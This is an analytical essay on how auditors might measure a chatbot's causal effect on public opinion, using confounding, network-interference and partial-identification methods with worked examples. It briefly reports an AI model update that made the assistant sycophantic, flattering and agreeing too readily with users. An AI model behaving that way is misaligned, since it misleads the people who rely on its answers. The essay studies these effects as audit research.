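Rebuttals may draw attention to rumours, or officials may tend to rebut rumours that are already spreading quickly. The tests do not rule out the second explanation. A measure of how much information the summaries contained about whether anyone had intervened fell only from 0.163 to 0.140, where zero would mean none was detectable. The intervals in the table account for which events were sampled, but not for this bias.

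Information about the interventions also improved the projections only slightly. On 37 test events, the mean squared error was 0.0513 without this information and 0.0499 with it, an improvement of about 3%. Only eight of those events had an intervention, and for them the improvement was under 2%.

The program also did not reliably identify which posts had triggered which others. The researchers had labelled 290 real pairs of posts, half of them as causal, and only 52% of the pairs the program called causal were labelled that way. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.63 at the preset threshold, below the 0.67 a program would get by calling every pair causal. On artificial data, by contrast, 94% of its positive answers were correct.

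Ren and colleagues' method takes its baseline from how real people behaved, which is a clear advantage over a population of agents. But it needs comparable events with and without the intervention. That might be feasible for a short-lived action, such as a company correcting its assistant's answers about a breaking story. An assistant that millions of people use every day is present in every event after its launch, so the records contain no recent events without it. An auditor could use events from before the launch only if they could separate the effect of the assistant's arrival from the effects of everything else that had changed since then.

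## Separating the assistant from news media and rival assistants

Other influences on public opinion also change in the months after an assistant launches. For example, an election campaign may begin, newspapers may take up a new subject, or rival companies may release assistants. An auditor who has data on these influences can adjust for them by comparing only people or places where those influences were the same. Whether adjusting for an influence improves the estimate depends on how it is connected to the assistant.

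### Common causes, channels and partners

An election can be a common cause, affecting both use of the assistant and opinion. In an invented example, people in closely contested regions hear more about a carbon tax from the campaigns and also have more reason to ask a chatbot about it. Closely contested regions and other regions have equal populations, and the assistant raises its users' support for the tax by 2 points in both.

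| Region | Share using the assistant | Support among users | Support among non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested | 60% | 62% | 60% |
| Safe | 20% | 52% | 50% |
| Both together | 40% | 59.5% | 53.3% |

An auditor who compares all users with all non-users finds a difference of about 6 points, because most users live where the campaign was already raising support. Comparing users and non-users within each kind of region adjusts for region, the common cause, and gives the correct difference of 2 points.

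Newspapers can carry the assistant's influence to people. Suppose an assistant launches in only some regions. It directly raises support for a tax there by 2 points, and local journalists who use it print its arguments, which adds another point, for a full effect of 3 points. An auditor who compares regions with equal coverage of the tax removes the journalists' contribution and finds 2 points at best.

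Adjusting for news coverage can hide the assistant's effect entirely if the assistant changes opinion partly through that coverage. For example, support may rise by 3 points in a region with the assistant, while a region without it gets as much coverage because of a heatwave. If the heatwave itself raises support by 2 points and the coverage adds 1, support there also rises by 3 points, and the assistant appears to have had no effect.

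The media also influence the assistant. Leading chatbots cite partisan websites and repeat their talking points in news summaries that look neutral, according to two news researchers whose Politico article appears in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026). An auditor can safely adjust for what a website published before the assistant's launch, but should not deduct the effect of every argument the assistant copied from it, since a user who would never have visited the website heard the argument because of the assistant.

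An influence can also be a partner, meaning that it changes how strongly the assistant affects people. In the earlier experiment on economic misconceptions, ChatGPT persuaded people less if they saw it as politically biased, so politicians' attacks on chatbots could weaken an assistant's effect. Suppose an assistant raises support by 4 points among people who have not heard such attacks and by 1 point among those who have. If half the population has heard them, the average effect is 2.5 points. A standard adjustment that assumes the same effect for everyone would hide the difference between the groups. The auditor needs a separate estimate for each group, because the average effect would fall to 1 point if the attacks reached everyone before the next election.

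One influence can play several roles. A newspaper may persuade its readers directly, supply the assistant with arguments and later quote the assistant's answers. Measurement dates help distinguish these roles, because an assistant cannot have changed coverage published before its launch. Coverage from a year after the launch could be a common cause of the assistant's answers and public opinion, a channel through which the assistant affects opinion, or both.

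### Outside influence on Twitter

Earlier research on social networks faced a similar problem. When two connected people post the same news story, one may have learned of it from the other, or both may have seen it on television. Myers, Zhu and Leskovec (2012), in *Information Diffusion and External Influence in Networks*, showed that the second case is easily mistaken for the first. They simulated giving a piece of information to randomly chosen Twitter users, with no influence between users. Once 10% of users had the information, about 30% of them appeared to have received it through the network, because they happened to follow someone who already had it.

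To separate the two sources, they modelled how a user comes to post a link. Each time someone the user follows posts the link, the user receives one exposure after a random delay. Outside sources produce further exposures, at a rate that varies over time but is the same for every user. After the x-th exposure, the probability that the user posts the link is

η(x) = (ρ₁/ρ₂) · x · exp(1 − x/ρ₂)

Here ρ₁ is the curve's peak probability, and ρ₂ is the number of exposures at which that peak occurs. The probability rises, then falls as the story becomes stale.

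Researchers can see who posted a link and when, but not the outside exposures or the curve. The program starts with a guess at the curve and finds the level of outside activity that best explains how many users had posted by each moment. It then holds that activity fixed, finds a better curve, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. On simulated networks, where the researchers knew the true values, both estimates were close to them.

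Myers and colleagues applied the method to all 3 billion tweets from January 2011, following 18,186 links among about 1.1 million users. On average, 71% of exposures came from the network and 29% from outside. The outside share was about 47% for political news and 18% for entertainment, although the estimate for political news is based on only 25 links. In a case study of the shooting of Congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords, estimated outside activity rose within ten hours of each of four real developments in the story.

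The assumption that outside sources reach everyone equally is doubtful for politics. If climate campaigners follow one another and read the same newspaper, links to its articles will cluster among them, and the method will attribute some of the newspaper's influence to Twitter. Myers and colleagues suggested relaxing this assumption in later work. The method also does not measure whether anyone changed their mind, because it tracks only links.

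A successor, *Demarcating Endogenous and Exogenous Opinion Dynamics* (Koley, Saha and colleagues, 2021), models opinions directly. It gives each message a sentiment score and treats a user's opinion as a personal starting point plus the fading influence of messages from people they follow. Its program, CherryPick, looks for the set of messages that allows the most precise estimates of this influence. It labels those messages as driven by the network and the rest as driven from outside.

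Nobody knew the true source of the real tweets, so Koley and colleagues judged the program mainly by how well it forecast later opinions. It forecast them better than several competitors did, but that does not show that its labels are right. A program might forecast well by discarding unusual messages, whatever caused them.

Neither method distinguishes one outside source from another. An assistant's influence would fall into the same category as television's, and if a user posted a chatbot's answer, any further spread would count as network influence. The bounds in *The Impact of External Sources on the Friedkin-Johnsen Model* also cover two outside sources at once, but an auditor could not use them to determine which one had caused a rise in the polls.

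### The Facebook experiment and its changing control group

A randomised experiment rules out common causes without a model of the media, because both groups live through the same news. However, the company can still change its product during the experiment, which led to a dispute over the best-known experiment on a social media feed.

The earlier study that found no political effect from switching the algorithm off was *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, by Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), which covered Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. On Facebook, they gave a random group of users a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020 and compared them with users who kept the algorithmic feed. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed.

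Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that the "usual" feed was not typical at the time. Facebook's owner, Meta, made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes around the election to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Using a separate dataset from Meta, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% from election day until early March. They argued that readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation.

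In a rough calculation that sets the untrustworthy share in the chronological feed to 100, the share in the algorithmic feed is 59. If the emergency changes had cut the algorithmic share by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them (59 ÷ 0.76). The algorithmic feed would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but the gap would have been 22 points instead of 41. The real correction could well differ, because the drop began almost six weeks into the experiment and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently.

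Bagchi and colleagues also compared outcomes over time, with no control group. The election could have changed what people shared even if Meta had not changed its algorithm. They note that a surge in election misinformation may have hidden part of the algorithm's effect, in which case the 24% figure would be too low.

Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that the results might have differed with another ranking system. According to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, Meta and its research partners responded to the criticism by saying that the company had no control over the paper's conclusions, and Meta added that it had been transparent with the researchers about its actions. Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of *Science*, saw no need for a correction at that point but published an editorial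 to inform readers of the concerns. Later, *Reply to González-Bailón et al* objected that none of the collaboration's original publications had explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

The response about independence leaves open what the experiment measured. Random assignment still supports a comparison between the chronological feed and the algorithm as it ran that autumn. But the effect of leaving the algorithmic feed depends on which algorithm people leave, so the emergency changes helped determine the result, and it may not apply to a period without them.

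An audit of a chatbot would face the same problem if the company updated its model halfway through. Bagchi and colleagues add that a company could conceivably alter its product to look better while researchers were studying it. A dated record of every update would at least show the auditor which versions people had used.

### Two assistants that would each have been enough

Even a complete record of updates would not show how to divide credit for an effect that two assistants share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that support for the carbon tax is 54% with assistants A and B both in use, but would be 53% with only one of them and 50% with neither. This is overdetermination, in which each of several causes is enough to produce much of an outcome, so removing any one changes little.

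| Calculation for A | Result | Question it answers | Total for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove A from the present market | 54 − 53 = 1 | What would change if only A disappeared? | 2 |
| Add A to a market with no assistants | 53 − 50 = 3 | What would A do if it were the only assistant? | 6 |
| Average the two (Shapley division) | (3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2 | What share of the joint effect should A receive? | 4 |

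The joint effect is 4 points, but the removal effects add up to only 2 because they leave out people whom either assistant could persuade. In a group of 100 people, for example, four support the tax because of the assistants. Only A could have persuaded one of them, only B could have persuaded another, and either could have persuaded the remaining two. Removing A changes only the first person's view, and removing B changes only the second's. Adding each assistant separately to a market with no assistants counts the remaining two people twice, so the total in the second row is 6.

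The removal effect corresponds to the replacement baseline if A's users would otherwise turn to B. A government deciding whether to suspend A would want to know the removal effect. The figure of 3 is more relevant to a country where A is about to become the first assistant available.

Shapley division, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, considers every order in which the assistants could be introduced one at a time and gives each assistant the average of what it adds. A adds 3 points if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so it receives 2. The shares always add up to the joint effect, identical assistants receive identical shares, and an assistant that never changes anything receives zero.

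An auditor could use the real launch order instead. If A launched first, it would receive 3 points and B would receive 1. These also add up to 4, but two assistants with the same influence would receive very different shares because of their launch dates.

Removal effects can also add up to more than the joint effect. Suppose each assistant alone would raise support from 50% to only 51%, but both together raise it to 54%, because some people change their minds only after hearing an argument from two sources. Removing either assistant lowers support by 3 points, so the removal effects total 6 points when the joint effect is 4. The total is too high because it counts twice the two people in every hundred who would change back whichever assistant was removed.

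One drawback of Shapley division is that a company's share depends on how its assistants are counted. Suppose A's owner in the first example launches an identical assistant under a second brand, and support stays at 54% whenever at least two of the three assistants are available. Each assistant now receives a third of the 4 points. The owner's total rises from 2 to 2.67 and B's share falls from 2 to 1.33, although neither B nor public opinion has changed. The auditor therefore has to decide whether to count brands, companies or underlying models, and whether to include newspapers.

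The division also depends on markets that nobody has observed. For example, a large assistant might raise support from 50% to 54% on its own and have a rival that few people use. If the large assistant did not exist, everyone would move to the rival and support would be 53%. Removing the rival from today's market would not change support, but the rival's Shapley share is (3 + 0) ÷ 2, or 1.5 points. Much of that share comes from the effect the rival would have on users it has never had.

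### How far a firm can steer its users

Performative power, the measure from the opening section, avoids dividing the change among the assistant, news media and rival assistants. It is the largest average change that a firm could cause by changing its own system. Hardt and colleagues treat the rest of the market as background conditions, so an auditor does not need to define the market or model its prices. The effect of any one action is a lower bound on the firm's power, because that power is the maximum effect across all the actions the firm could take.

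One proposed method for recommenders puts a lower bound on a platform's power over what people watch. Suppose existing research shows how much viewing changes when a platform swaps the first and second items in its list. The platform could make that swap for everyone, so its power is at least as large as the average change, assuming that viewers do not influence one another. A similar study of a chatbot could vary which side's argument comes first in an answer, but it would need to account for users influencing one another.

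Competition can reduce performative power in two ways. The simpler one is that each firm reaches fewer people. If participants choose at random among ten firms, a change by one firm reaches a tenth of them, so each firm has a tenth of a monopoly's power. Hardt and colleagues note that if all the firms colluded, their power would add up to that of a monopoly.

The second way is that people can leave. In one of their models, participants change their own behaviour to get a favourable decision, as a video maker might shorten videos so that a platform ranks them higher. They will bear this cost only up to the amount by which the service is better than their best alternative. This gives the bound

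P ≤ 2 · L · Δγ

where P is performative power, Δγ is the service's advantage over the alternative, and L is the greatest distance a participant can move per unit of cost. The 2 appears because a participant's present and future positions may lie on opposite sides of the original one. If a service is worth 10 units to everybody and the best alternative is worth 8, Δγ is 2. If the alternative is also worth 10, the firm has no power to impose such changes. In a related model with two competing firms, where participants always choose the better offer, each firm's power falls to zero once neither can gain by changing its policy.

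That result depends on participants noticing the burden and switching to another firm. A video maker knows when a platform demands shorter videos, but someone who reads a slightly biased answer about a carbon tax may not notice the bias and may keep using the assistant. Competition on price or quality would then do little to limit political influence. The argument about each firm's reach would still apply, although many people use several assistants.

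Performative power can also be large when the removal effect is small. In the first example, removing A lowers support from 54% to 53% because its users move to B and hear much the same arguments. If A instead kept its users and began to argue against the tax, support might fall to 51%. A's performative power would then be at least 3 points, three times its removal effect. An auditor interested in what a company might do at the next election would want to measure performative power.

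### Whether assistants push in the same direction

The amount of overdetermination in practice depends on what rival assistants tell their users. Burn-Murdoch's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, a Financial Times analysis from March 2026, tested how popular chatbots shape conversations about policy and society. It drew on tens of thousands of responses to the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of US voters, according to MediaCat's *Will AI calm us all down a bit?* Kotran's *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* (2026) describes the work as a simulation, so the Financial Times analysis does not show that real users changed their minds.

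All the assistants steered people away from the most extreme positions. GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek nudged people towards the centre-left by similar amounts, while Grok nudged them towards the centre-right. Most people would therefore move slightly left with the first three and right with Grok. Burn-Murdoch found that the pattern remained after allowing for which party's supporters use each assistant and for chatbots' tendency to agree with their users. UnHerd (2026) called the analysis "at best, questionable".

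A Washington Post test produced a different result for Grok. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) put more than two dozen political questions to the models behind popular chatbots. On average, Grok cited left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones. The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in nearly every answer, while Gemini presented both sides in more than 90% of its answers. The results for Grok may differ because the Financial Times estimated which way conversations would move people, whereas the Post counted which side's arguments appeared. The companies may also have updated their models between March and June.

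Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology and their colleagues had six models carry out 77 writing tasks on 107 Swedish political issues, which produced about 148,000 texts. The models usually ended up near the middle of Swedish politics and favoured no single party, according to Chalmers's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). Grok was the exception, with large deviations on migration, crime and gender. Danish researchers found, however, that popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties when users asked directly whom to vote for, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026).

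Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent*, asked 31 models to vote on bills, court cases and survey questions. Many models looked moderate overall because their liberal views on some topics offset conservative views on others. In an experiment, people who discussed an issue with a chatbot were up to 5 percentage points more likely to express the chatbot's view. Two assistants with the same average position could therefore push opinion on a carbon tax in opposite directions. In the voting test, the models had to pick a side while playing a voter, judge or politician, so their ordinary answers may be less one-sided.

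Other research compares the wording of answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto, and converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Responses from different models had an average similarity of 71% to 82%, depending on the pair of models, and some shared whole phrases.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argued in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that much of the similarity between responses comes from answering the same request. Two metaphors about time will resemble each other even if one compares it to a river and the other to a thief. They found that 20% to 32% of response pairs that expressed different ideas still had a similarity above 0.8, the original paper's threshold for convergence. Pairs in the original study exceeded that threshold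 two to three times as often, so some convergence remained. When 15 newer models wrote metaphors about time, 80.5% of the responses mentioned a river.

Schaeffer and colleagues also criticised the original study for having no human comparison. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) provides one, covering 23 models and 13 languages. Most pairs of models were more alike than pairs of people. But answers from the same model were more alike than answers from different models (0.857 compared with 0.750), so switching assistants brings some variety.

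Similar wording does not imply similar political influence, since two answers about a carbon tax can share most of their vocabulary and reach opposite conclusions. Tsirtsis and colleagues provide more relevant evidence, finding that models from different companies shift the stance of edited posts in largely similar ways. Overall, the evidence supports substantial overlap among several leading assistants, with Grok differing on at least some issues, but it does not show how much of any change in opinion they share.

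The relevant overlap between assistants also depends on where each one's users would go if it disappeared. Suppose, hypothetically, that assistant A raises its users' support for the tax by 2 points. Without A, 80% of them would move to an assistant with the same effect and 20% to assistant B, which lowers support by 1 point. Their new assistants would raise support by an average of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4 points, so A's removal effect among its users is only 2 − 1.4 = 0.6 points. If all of B's users would move to an assistant like A, B's removal effect is −1 − 2 = −3 points. B influences its users less than A does, but its removal effect is five times as large because nothing similar would replace it.

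### When every firm can point to its rivals

Suppose a country has five identical assistants, any one of which would be enough to raise support for the carbon tax from 50% to 54%. Each company can truthfully tell an auditor that support would still be 54% without its product. The objection to a test that limits each assistant's removal effect to one point is that, in a uniform market like this one, every assistant passes even though together they have moved opinion by four points.

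It would also give companies a reason to make their assistants alike. In the earlier example, the company behind the dissenting assistant could reduce its measured effect to zero by copying its rivals. The audit would count this as an improvement, even though the public would then hear one view of the tax instead of two.

Defenders of the removal effect can reply that it still correctly predicts what acting against one company would achieve. Suspending one of the five assistants would inconvenience its users without changing opinion. On this view, the whole market causes the harm and only a measure covering all five assistants could change it, so the companies have not escaped blame through a loophole. But this argument supports using the removal effect only to predict the results of acting against one company, and does not show that each company contributed nothing.

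Courts have faced a similar problem with fires. In the 1920 case *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway*, a fire that the plaintiff blamed on a railway engine may have merged with another before burning his property. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that the railway was liable if its fire was a material or substantial factor in the damage, even if the other fire would have destroyed the property anyway. By the same reasoning, a company could not excuse its assistant's influence merely by showing that a rival would have had the same effect. This test can identify who contributed to a change in opinion, but it doesn't measure how many points to attribute to each contributor.

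One way to assign responsibility is to measure the assistants' joint effect and divide it. Shapley division would give each of the five identical assistants 0.8 of the four points. Dividing by market share is simpler and has a legal precedent in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, a 1980 case about the drug DES. The California Supreme Court allowed a woman to sue several manufacturers although she could not show which one had made the pills her mother took, and it tied each company's liability to its market share. But each pill had one maker, while several assistants may have influenced the same voter. Dividing by five would also let every company in the example pass a one-point limit again, so division can allocate responsibility but cannot replace a limit on the total effect.

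Companies could object that a limit on total opinion change makes each one answerable for its competitors. A firm that launched a balanced assistant into a market with four slanted ones might face restrictions because of the other four. Performative power offers a partial answer, since it concerns only changes the firm itself could make. But if five assistants each have a fifth of the users, each may have little performative power even though all five push opinion the same way. This could happen without collusion if the firms trained on similar text or copied a successful rival.

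## Whether one assistant's effect can be identified

An auditor can divide a joint effect among five assistants only if they can first estimate what happens when each one is present or absent. To be estimated, these causal quantities must be identified, meaning that the available data and stated assumptions allow only one value for each. A larger sample does not help with a quantity that isn't identified. If the polls would be exactly the same whether an assistant raised support for the carbon tax by four points or did nothing, interviewing more people cannot show which happened.

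A sceptic can argue that no single assistant's population effect is identified. Steps 1 to 4 are premises, and step 5 is the conclusion.

1. The population effect compares two states of a whole society, and only one of them ever happens.
2. Parts of the society can stand in for the missing state only if influence between the parts is limited.
3. Those parts must also differ in their exposure to the assistant for reasons unrelated to opinion.
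4. A product that launched almost everywhere at once, among rivals, offers little variation of that kind.
5. So data alone do not fix the effect.

### One country, observed once

Premise 1 is true of every causal question. Drug trials estimate what would have happened without the drug by observing other patients who didn't take it. But a drug trial has hundreds of patients, while a population effect concerns a single country, so the objection works only if parts of the country can stand in for the whole.

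Researchers also established that smoking causes lung cancer without randomly assigning anyone to smoke. For social media, Felton similarly recommends combining studies with different weaknesses, such as trials of whole schools, comparisons between countries and interviews. This strategy works better for large effects than for small ones. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues pointed out that if smokers have nine times the lung-cancer risk of non-smokers, a hidden cause that explained the whole difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. But a one-point change in support for a carbon tax could result from something as minor as a slightly hotter summer.

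Felton also distinguishes the effects of a cause from the causes of an effect. A trial measures the effects of a cause, such as how far an assistant moves opinion in the places that receive it. An auditor who wants to know why support for the carbon tax rose last year is asking about the causes of an effect, and the two answers agree only if conditions in the trial matched conditions last year. Felton knows of no formal method for attributing a trend across a whole population to one cause. A method for single events, such as one person's death, assumes that the cause never has the opposite effect on anyone. Here that would mean the assistant reduced nobody's support for the tax, which is hard to believe.

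### How much influence an auditor has to rule out

Manski (2013), in *Identification of treatment response with social interactions*, describes a range from no influence between people to unlimited influence. With no influence, a person's opinion depends only on whether they use the assistant themselves. With unlimited influence, it can depend in any way on who else in the country uses it. In between, influence may stay within a known group, or the number of other users may matter but not who they are.

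When no limit is placed on how people influence one another, premise 2 is a theorem. Basse and Airoldi proved that randomisation alone cannot make an estimate reliable in this case. They also showed that for any estimation method and any experiment that randomly splits people between two arms, some pattern of influence gives a mean squared error of at least M²/8, where M is the length of the opinion scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, that is a typical error of at least 35 points, however many people take part.

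If the researcher tosses a separate coin for each person, an unbiased estimator exists, but it returns zero unless every coin lands the same way. With 30 people, the chance of that is about 1 in 537 million.

If people's influence on one another is limited, as is realistic to assume, an experiment can still estimate an effect, but not the population effect the auditor wanted. *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference* (Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens, 2017) showed that ordinary experiments tolerate a moderate amount of influence, even if researchers know nothing about its form, provided that each participant shares a source of influence with few others on average. Such an experiment recovers the average effect of changing one person's access while everyone else's is assigned at random. In the earlier example of one mixed network with a random half of people using the assistant,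 that effect would be 2 points, while the population effect was 4.

Methods that don't need a map of who knows whom can estimate the full effect, but only by assuming limits on how people influence each other. *Estimating Total Treatment Effect in Randomized Experiments with Unknown Network Structure* (2022) describes choosing these limits as a balance between strong assumptions, which make the solution simple, and weak ones, which fit more real cases.

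Whether those restrictions are believable depends partly on who uses the product. In a 2010 working paper with the same title as the 2013 article, Manski found that random assignment generally has no identifying power when some people are leaders who may affect outcomes throughout the population. A party leader who prepares speeches with an assistant, or a columnist who tests arguments on it, would be a leader in this sense. Their audiences include people in both arms of any trial, so an auditor who compares the arms will miss any effect the assistant had on opinion through these leaders.

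### When people choose for themselves

Most evidence about a deployed assistant comes from people who decided for themselves whether to use it. Owusu and Avila Márquez (2026), in *Causal Identification under Interference*, worked out what a standard comparison of such people recovers when influence between them is unrestricted:

difference between users and non-users = average direct effect + bias

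The direct effect is the effect of a person's own use on their opinion when other people's use stays the same. Each part of the bias in estimating it is the product of how strongly other people's use affects a person's opinion and how much the social surroundings of users differ from those of comparable non-users. If a person's use is unrelated to other people's use, the second factor is zero and the bias disappears, however strong the influence. Identifying the direct effect also requires that people who look alike in the data are equally likely to become users.

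This is a serious objection to the sceptic, because it means influence between people does not by itself invalidate a comparison. Owusu and Avila Márquez illustrated this with simulations based on a study of temporary-agency workers in Tuscany. They set the true direct effect of an agency job on the chance of later holding a permanent contract at 18 percentage points.

| How people came to take agency jobs | Average bias, in percentage points |
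|---|---|
| Independently of one another | 0 |
| Whole postal districts together | 1.2 |
| Under a regional shock of the same size | 0.9 |
| Under a strong regional shock | 15.8 |

Chatbots spread in ways that resemble the lower rows. Friends recommend them to friends, and an employer may give one to a whole office on the same morning. Researchers generally cannot tell from the data whether the resulting bias is closer to 1 point or to 16, because they observe only one pattern of use. In the Italian data, about two thirds of agency workers lived in the 10% of postal districts with the most agency workers. That clustering could reflect differences between places that researchers can adjust for, such as distance to an agency, or shared shocks that they cannot see. So the objection to premise 3 replaces an unlikely condition with one that nobody can test. Even when the condition holds, the result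 is a direct effect, which omits everything that users pass on to non-users.

### A launch that reached everyone

Premise 4 describes how companies have behaved, but they could behave differently. Exposure also keeps changing long after a launch. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it had made the assistant sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree with users. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. An auditor with daily polls could look for a change in opinion on the dates the update was released and withdrawn.

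Those dates are of limited use because a general release leaves no region or group on the old version throughout. The auditor can only compare opinion before and after the release, which raises the same difficulties as national bans and launches. The comparison would also be between two versions of ChatGPT, so it could not measure either version's effect relative to no assistant.

A better reply to the sceptic is that the company can create the missing variation whenever it likes. OpenAI already runs A/B tests, in which it gives promising new models to a small number of users before a general release and compares those users' behaviour with everyone else's. The shortage of useful variation therefore results partly from what companies choose to randomise and measure.

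### Histories that fit the same polls

Without such an experiment, the conclusion in step 5 still holds, and the opinion-dynamics equations show why. If the balanced population has a stubbornness of 0.3 and innate opinions that average 0.5, and an AI moves every opinion people hear a tenth of the way towards 0.8, the formula that Tsirtsis and colleagues derived gives a final average of 0.557. Without AI, a balanced population settles at the average of its innate opinions, so innate opinions averaging 0.557 would produce the same final average with no assistant.

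Surveying every individual and knowing the whole network would not separate these histories. For any set of final opinions that arises with the AI, the same final opinions arise without it if each person's innate opinion is instead

x′ᵢ(0) = xᵢ(0) + [(1 − λᵢ) ÷ λᵢ] · Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · [f(xⱼ) − xⱼ]

provided the new values stay on the scale. Here xⱼ is person j's final opinion with the AI present, so the sum is the average amount by which the AI alters what person i hears. The fraction in front converts that amount into an equivalent change of innate opinion, which is larger for people who are less stubborn.

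Ana, Ben and Chloe have innate opinions of 20, 50 and 80. With an AI editor, their final opinions are 46.5, 66.7 and 77.6. They would reach the same final opinions without the AI if their innate opinions were 20.8, 54.1 and 80.3.

Polls from before the launch cannot identify the assistant's effect on their own, because innate opinions can drift, as they might after two hot summers. If innate opinions never changed, a rise in the average from 0.50 just before the launch to 0.557 two years later would point to the assistant, and an average of 0.557 at both times would show that opinion had not moved. Once drift is possible, all four of these invented histories fit the rise from 0.50 to 0.557.

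| History | Innate average two years after launch | Strength of the AI's pull (1 − m) | Final average | Population effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI did everything | 0.500 | 0.10 | 0.557 | 0.057 |
| Drift did everything | 0.557 | 0 | 0.557 | 0 |
| Drift and a weaker AI | 0.523 | 0.06 | 0.557 | 0.034 |
| A stronger AI, with drift the other way | 0.443 | 0.20 | 0.557 | 0.114 |

An auditor could rule out some of these histories by measuring the AI's pull separately, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did for edited posts. Stubbornness would still be uncertain, and changing its value would produce a different table.

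A longer run of old polls helps if the auditor assumes that the future resembles the past. Suppose average opinion never moved by more than 0.03 in any two years before the launch. If drift stayed within that limit afterwards, it added at most 0.03 to the 0.057 rise or offset at most 0.03 of the assistant's effect, so the effect lies between 0.027 and 0.087. The old polls can't show that the limit still held after the launch, and an unprecedented heatwave could have pushed drift past it.

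### Ranges instead of single values

A result like "between 0.027 and 0.087" reflects partial identification, in which data and assumptions confine a causal quantity to a range rather than fixing its exact value. Each assumption narrows the range, and a reader can see how much of the precision comes from the polls and how much from the auditor's assumptions.

Suppose that 30% of people use an assistant, and that 52% of non-users and 54% of the whole population support a policy. Support among users must then be about 58.7%. If the assistant had no effect on non-users, 52% of them would still have supported the policy without it, so they contribute 0.7 × 52 = 36.4 points to the national baseline. Nobody knows how many users would have supported it without the assistant. If none would have, the baseline is 36.4%, and if all would have, it is 66.4%. The range is 30 points wide because 30% of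 people are users, and a larger poll would not shrink it.

If using the assistant moves support among users by at most 5 points in either direction, their support without it would have been between about 53.7% and 63.7%, and the national baseline would be between 52.5% and 55.5%. The table shows other combinations.

| Assumptions | Baseline | Population effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Non-users unaffected | 36.4% to 66.4% | −12.4 to +17.6 |
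| Non-users unaffected, users moved by at most 5 points | 52.5% to 55.5% | −1.5 to +1.5 |
| Users moved by at most 5 points, non-users by at most 1 | 51.8% to 56.2% | −2.2 to +2.2 |
| The same limits, and the assistant never lowers support | 51.8% to 54% | 0 to +2.2 |
| The assistant never lowers support, with no other limit | 0% to 54% | 0 to +54 |
| None | 0% to 100% | −46 to +54 |

If influence between people is unrestricted, as in the last row, the polls don't rule out any baseline, because non-users might have held any opinion if nobody around them had used the assistant. The ranges also treat the poll figures as exact, so accounting for sampling error would widen the range in every row that relies on them.

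Assumptions about direction, such as the one in the fourth and fifth rows, can come from a theory of how people influence one another. In *Treatment response with social interactions*, Lazzati (2015) showed that conditions suggested by economic theory restrict the shape of people's possible outcomes enough to produce bounds. For a carbon tax, an auditor might argue that the assistant pushes everyone towards supporting the tax and that people move towards their friends' views, so wider use could only raise support. An assistant whose answers lean towards each user's own party would violate the first assumption, and CITP found signs of such a lean in ChatGPT.

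Another way to present the uncertainty is to ask how wrong an assumption would have to be before a conclusion failed. Owusu and Avila Márquez call the critical value a breakdown point, and a boundary made up of combinations of values a breakdown frontier. Their version concerns comparisons of treated and untreated people, but the idea carries over to the example. If k is the most that users moved and s the most that non-users moved, the national effect is certain to be within one point as long as

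0.3k + 0.7s ≤ 1

If non-users are unaffected, the conclusion holds until k reaches 3.3 points. If users moved by up to 2 points, it holds only if non-users moved by no more than about 0.6 points. Because non-users outnumber users, an error about how much friends influence non-users matters more than an equal error about the product's effect on users.

### Experiments that need the company's help

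Better assumptions narrow the range, but a well-designed experiment can replace some of them. The most informative designs require control over who receives the product. Only the company has that control, though a regulator could order the company to use it.

| Design | What it identifies | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Regional holdout: randomly chosen regions don't get the assistant | The population effect, if regions don't influence one another | Influence through national media and politics |
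| Randomised encouragement: everyone has access, and a random group gets a reason to use it | The effect on people who use it only because of the encouragement | People who would use it anyway, or never |
| Delayed access: a random group waits some months | The effect of having access for the length of the delay | Anything that takes longer to develop |
| Random assignment of versions | The difference between one version and another | Any effect that all the versions share |

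A regional holdout, which withholds the assistant from some regions, comes closest to measuring the quantity in a collective-effect constraint. Residents of those regions could still use rival assistants, so the design estimates the replacement baseline. To approximate the no-technology baseline, a regulator would have to withhold every assistant. A holdout works best before the product has reached anyone, because removing an assistant after two years shows the effect of withdrawal, which may be smaller than the effect of introduction. Like any community trial, a holdout is also less accurate if influence crosses regional boundaries or residents find ways to use the blocked assistant.

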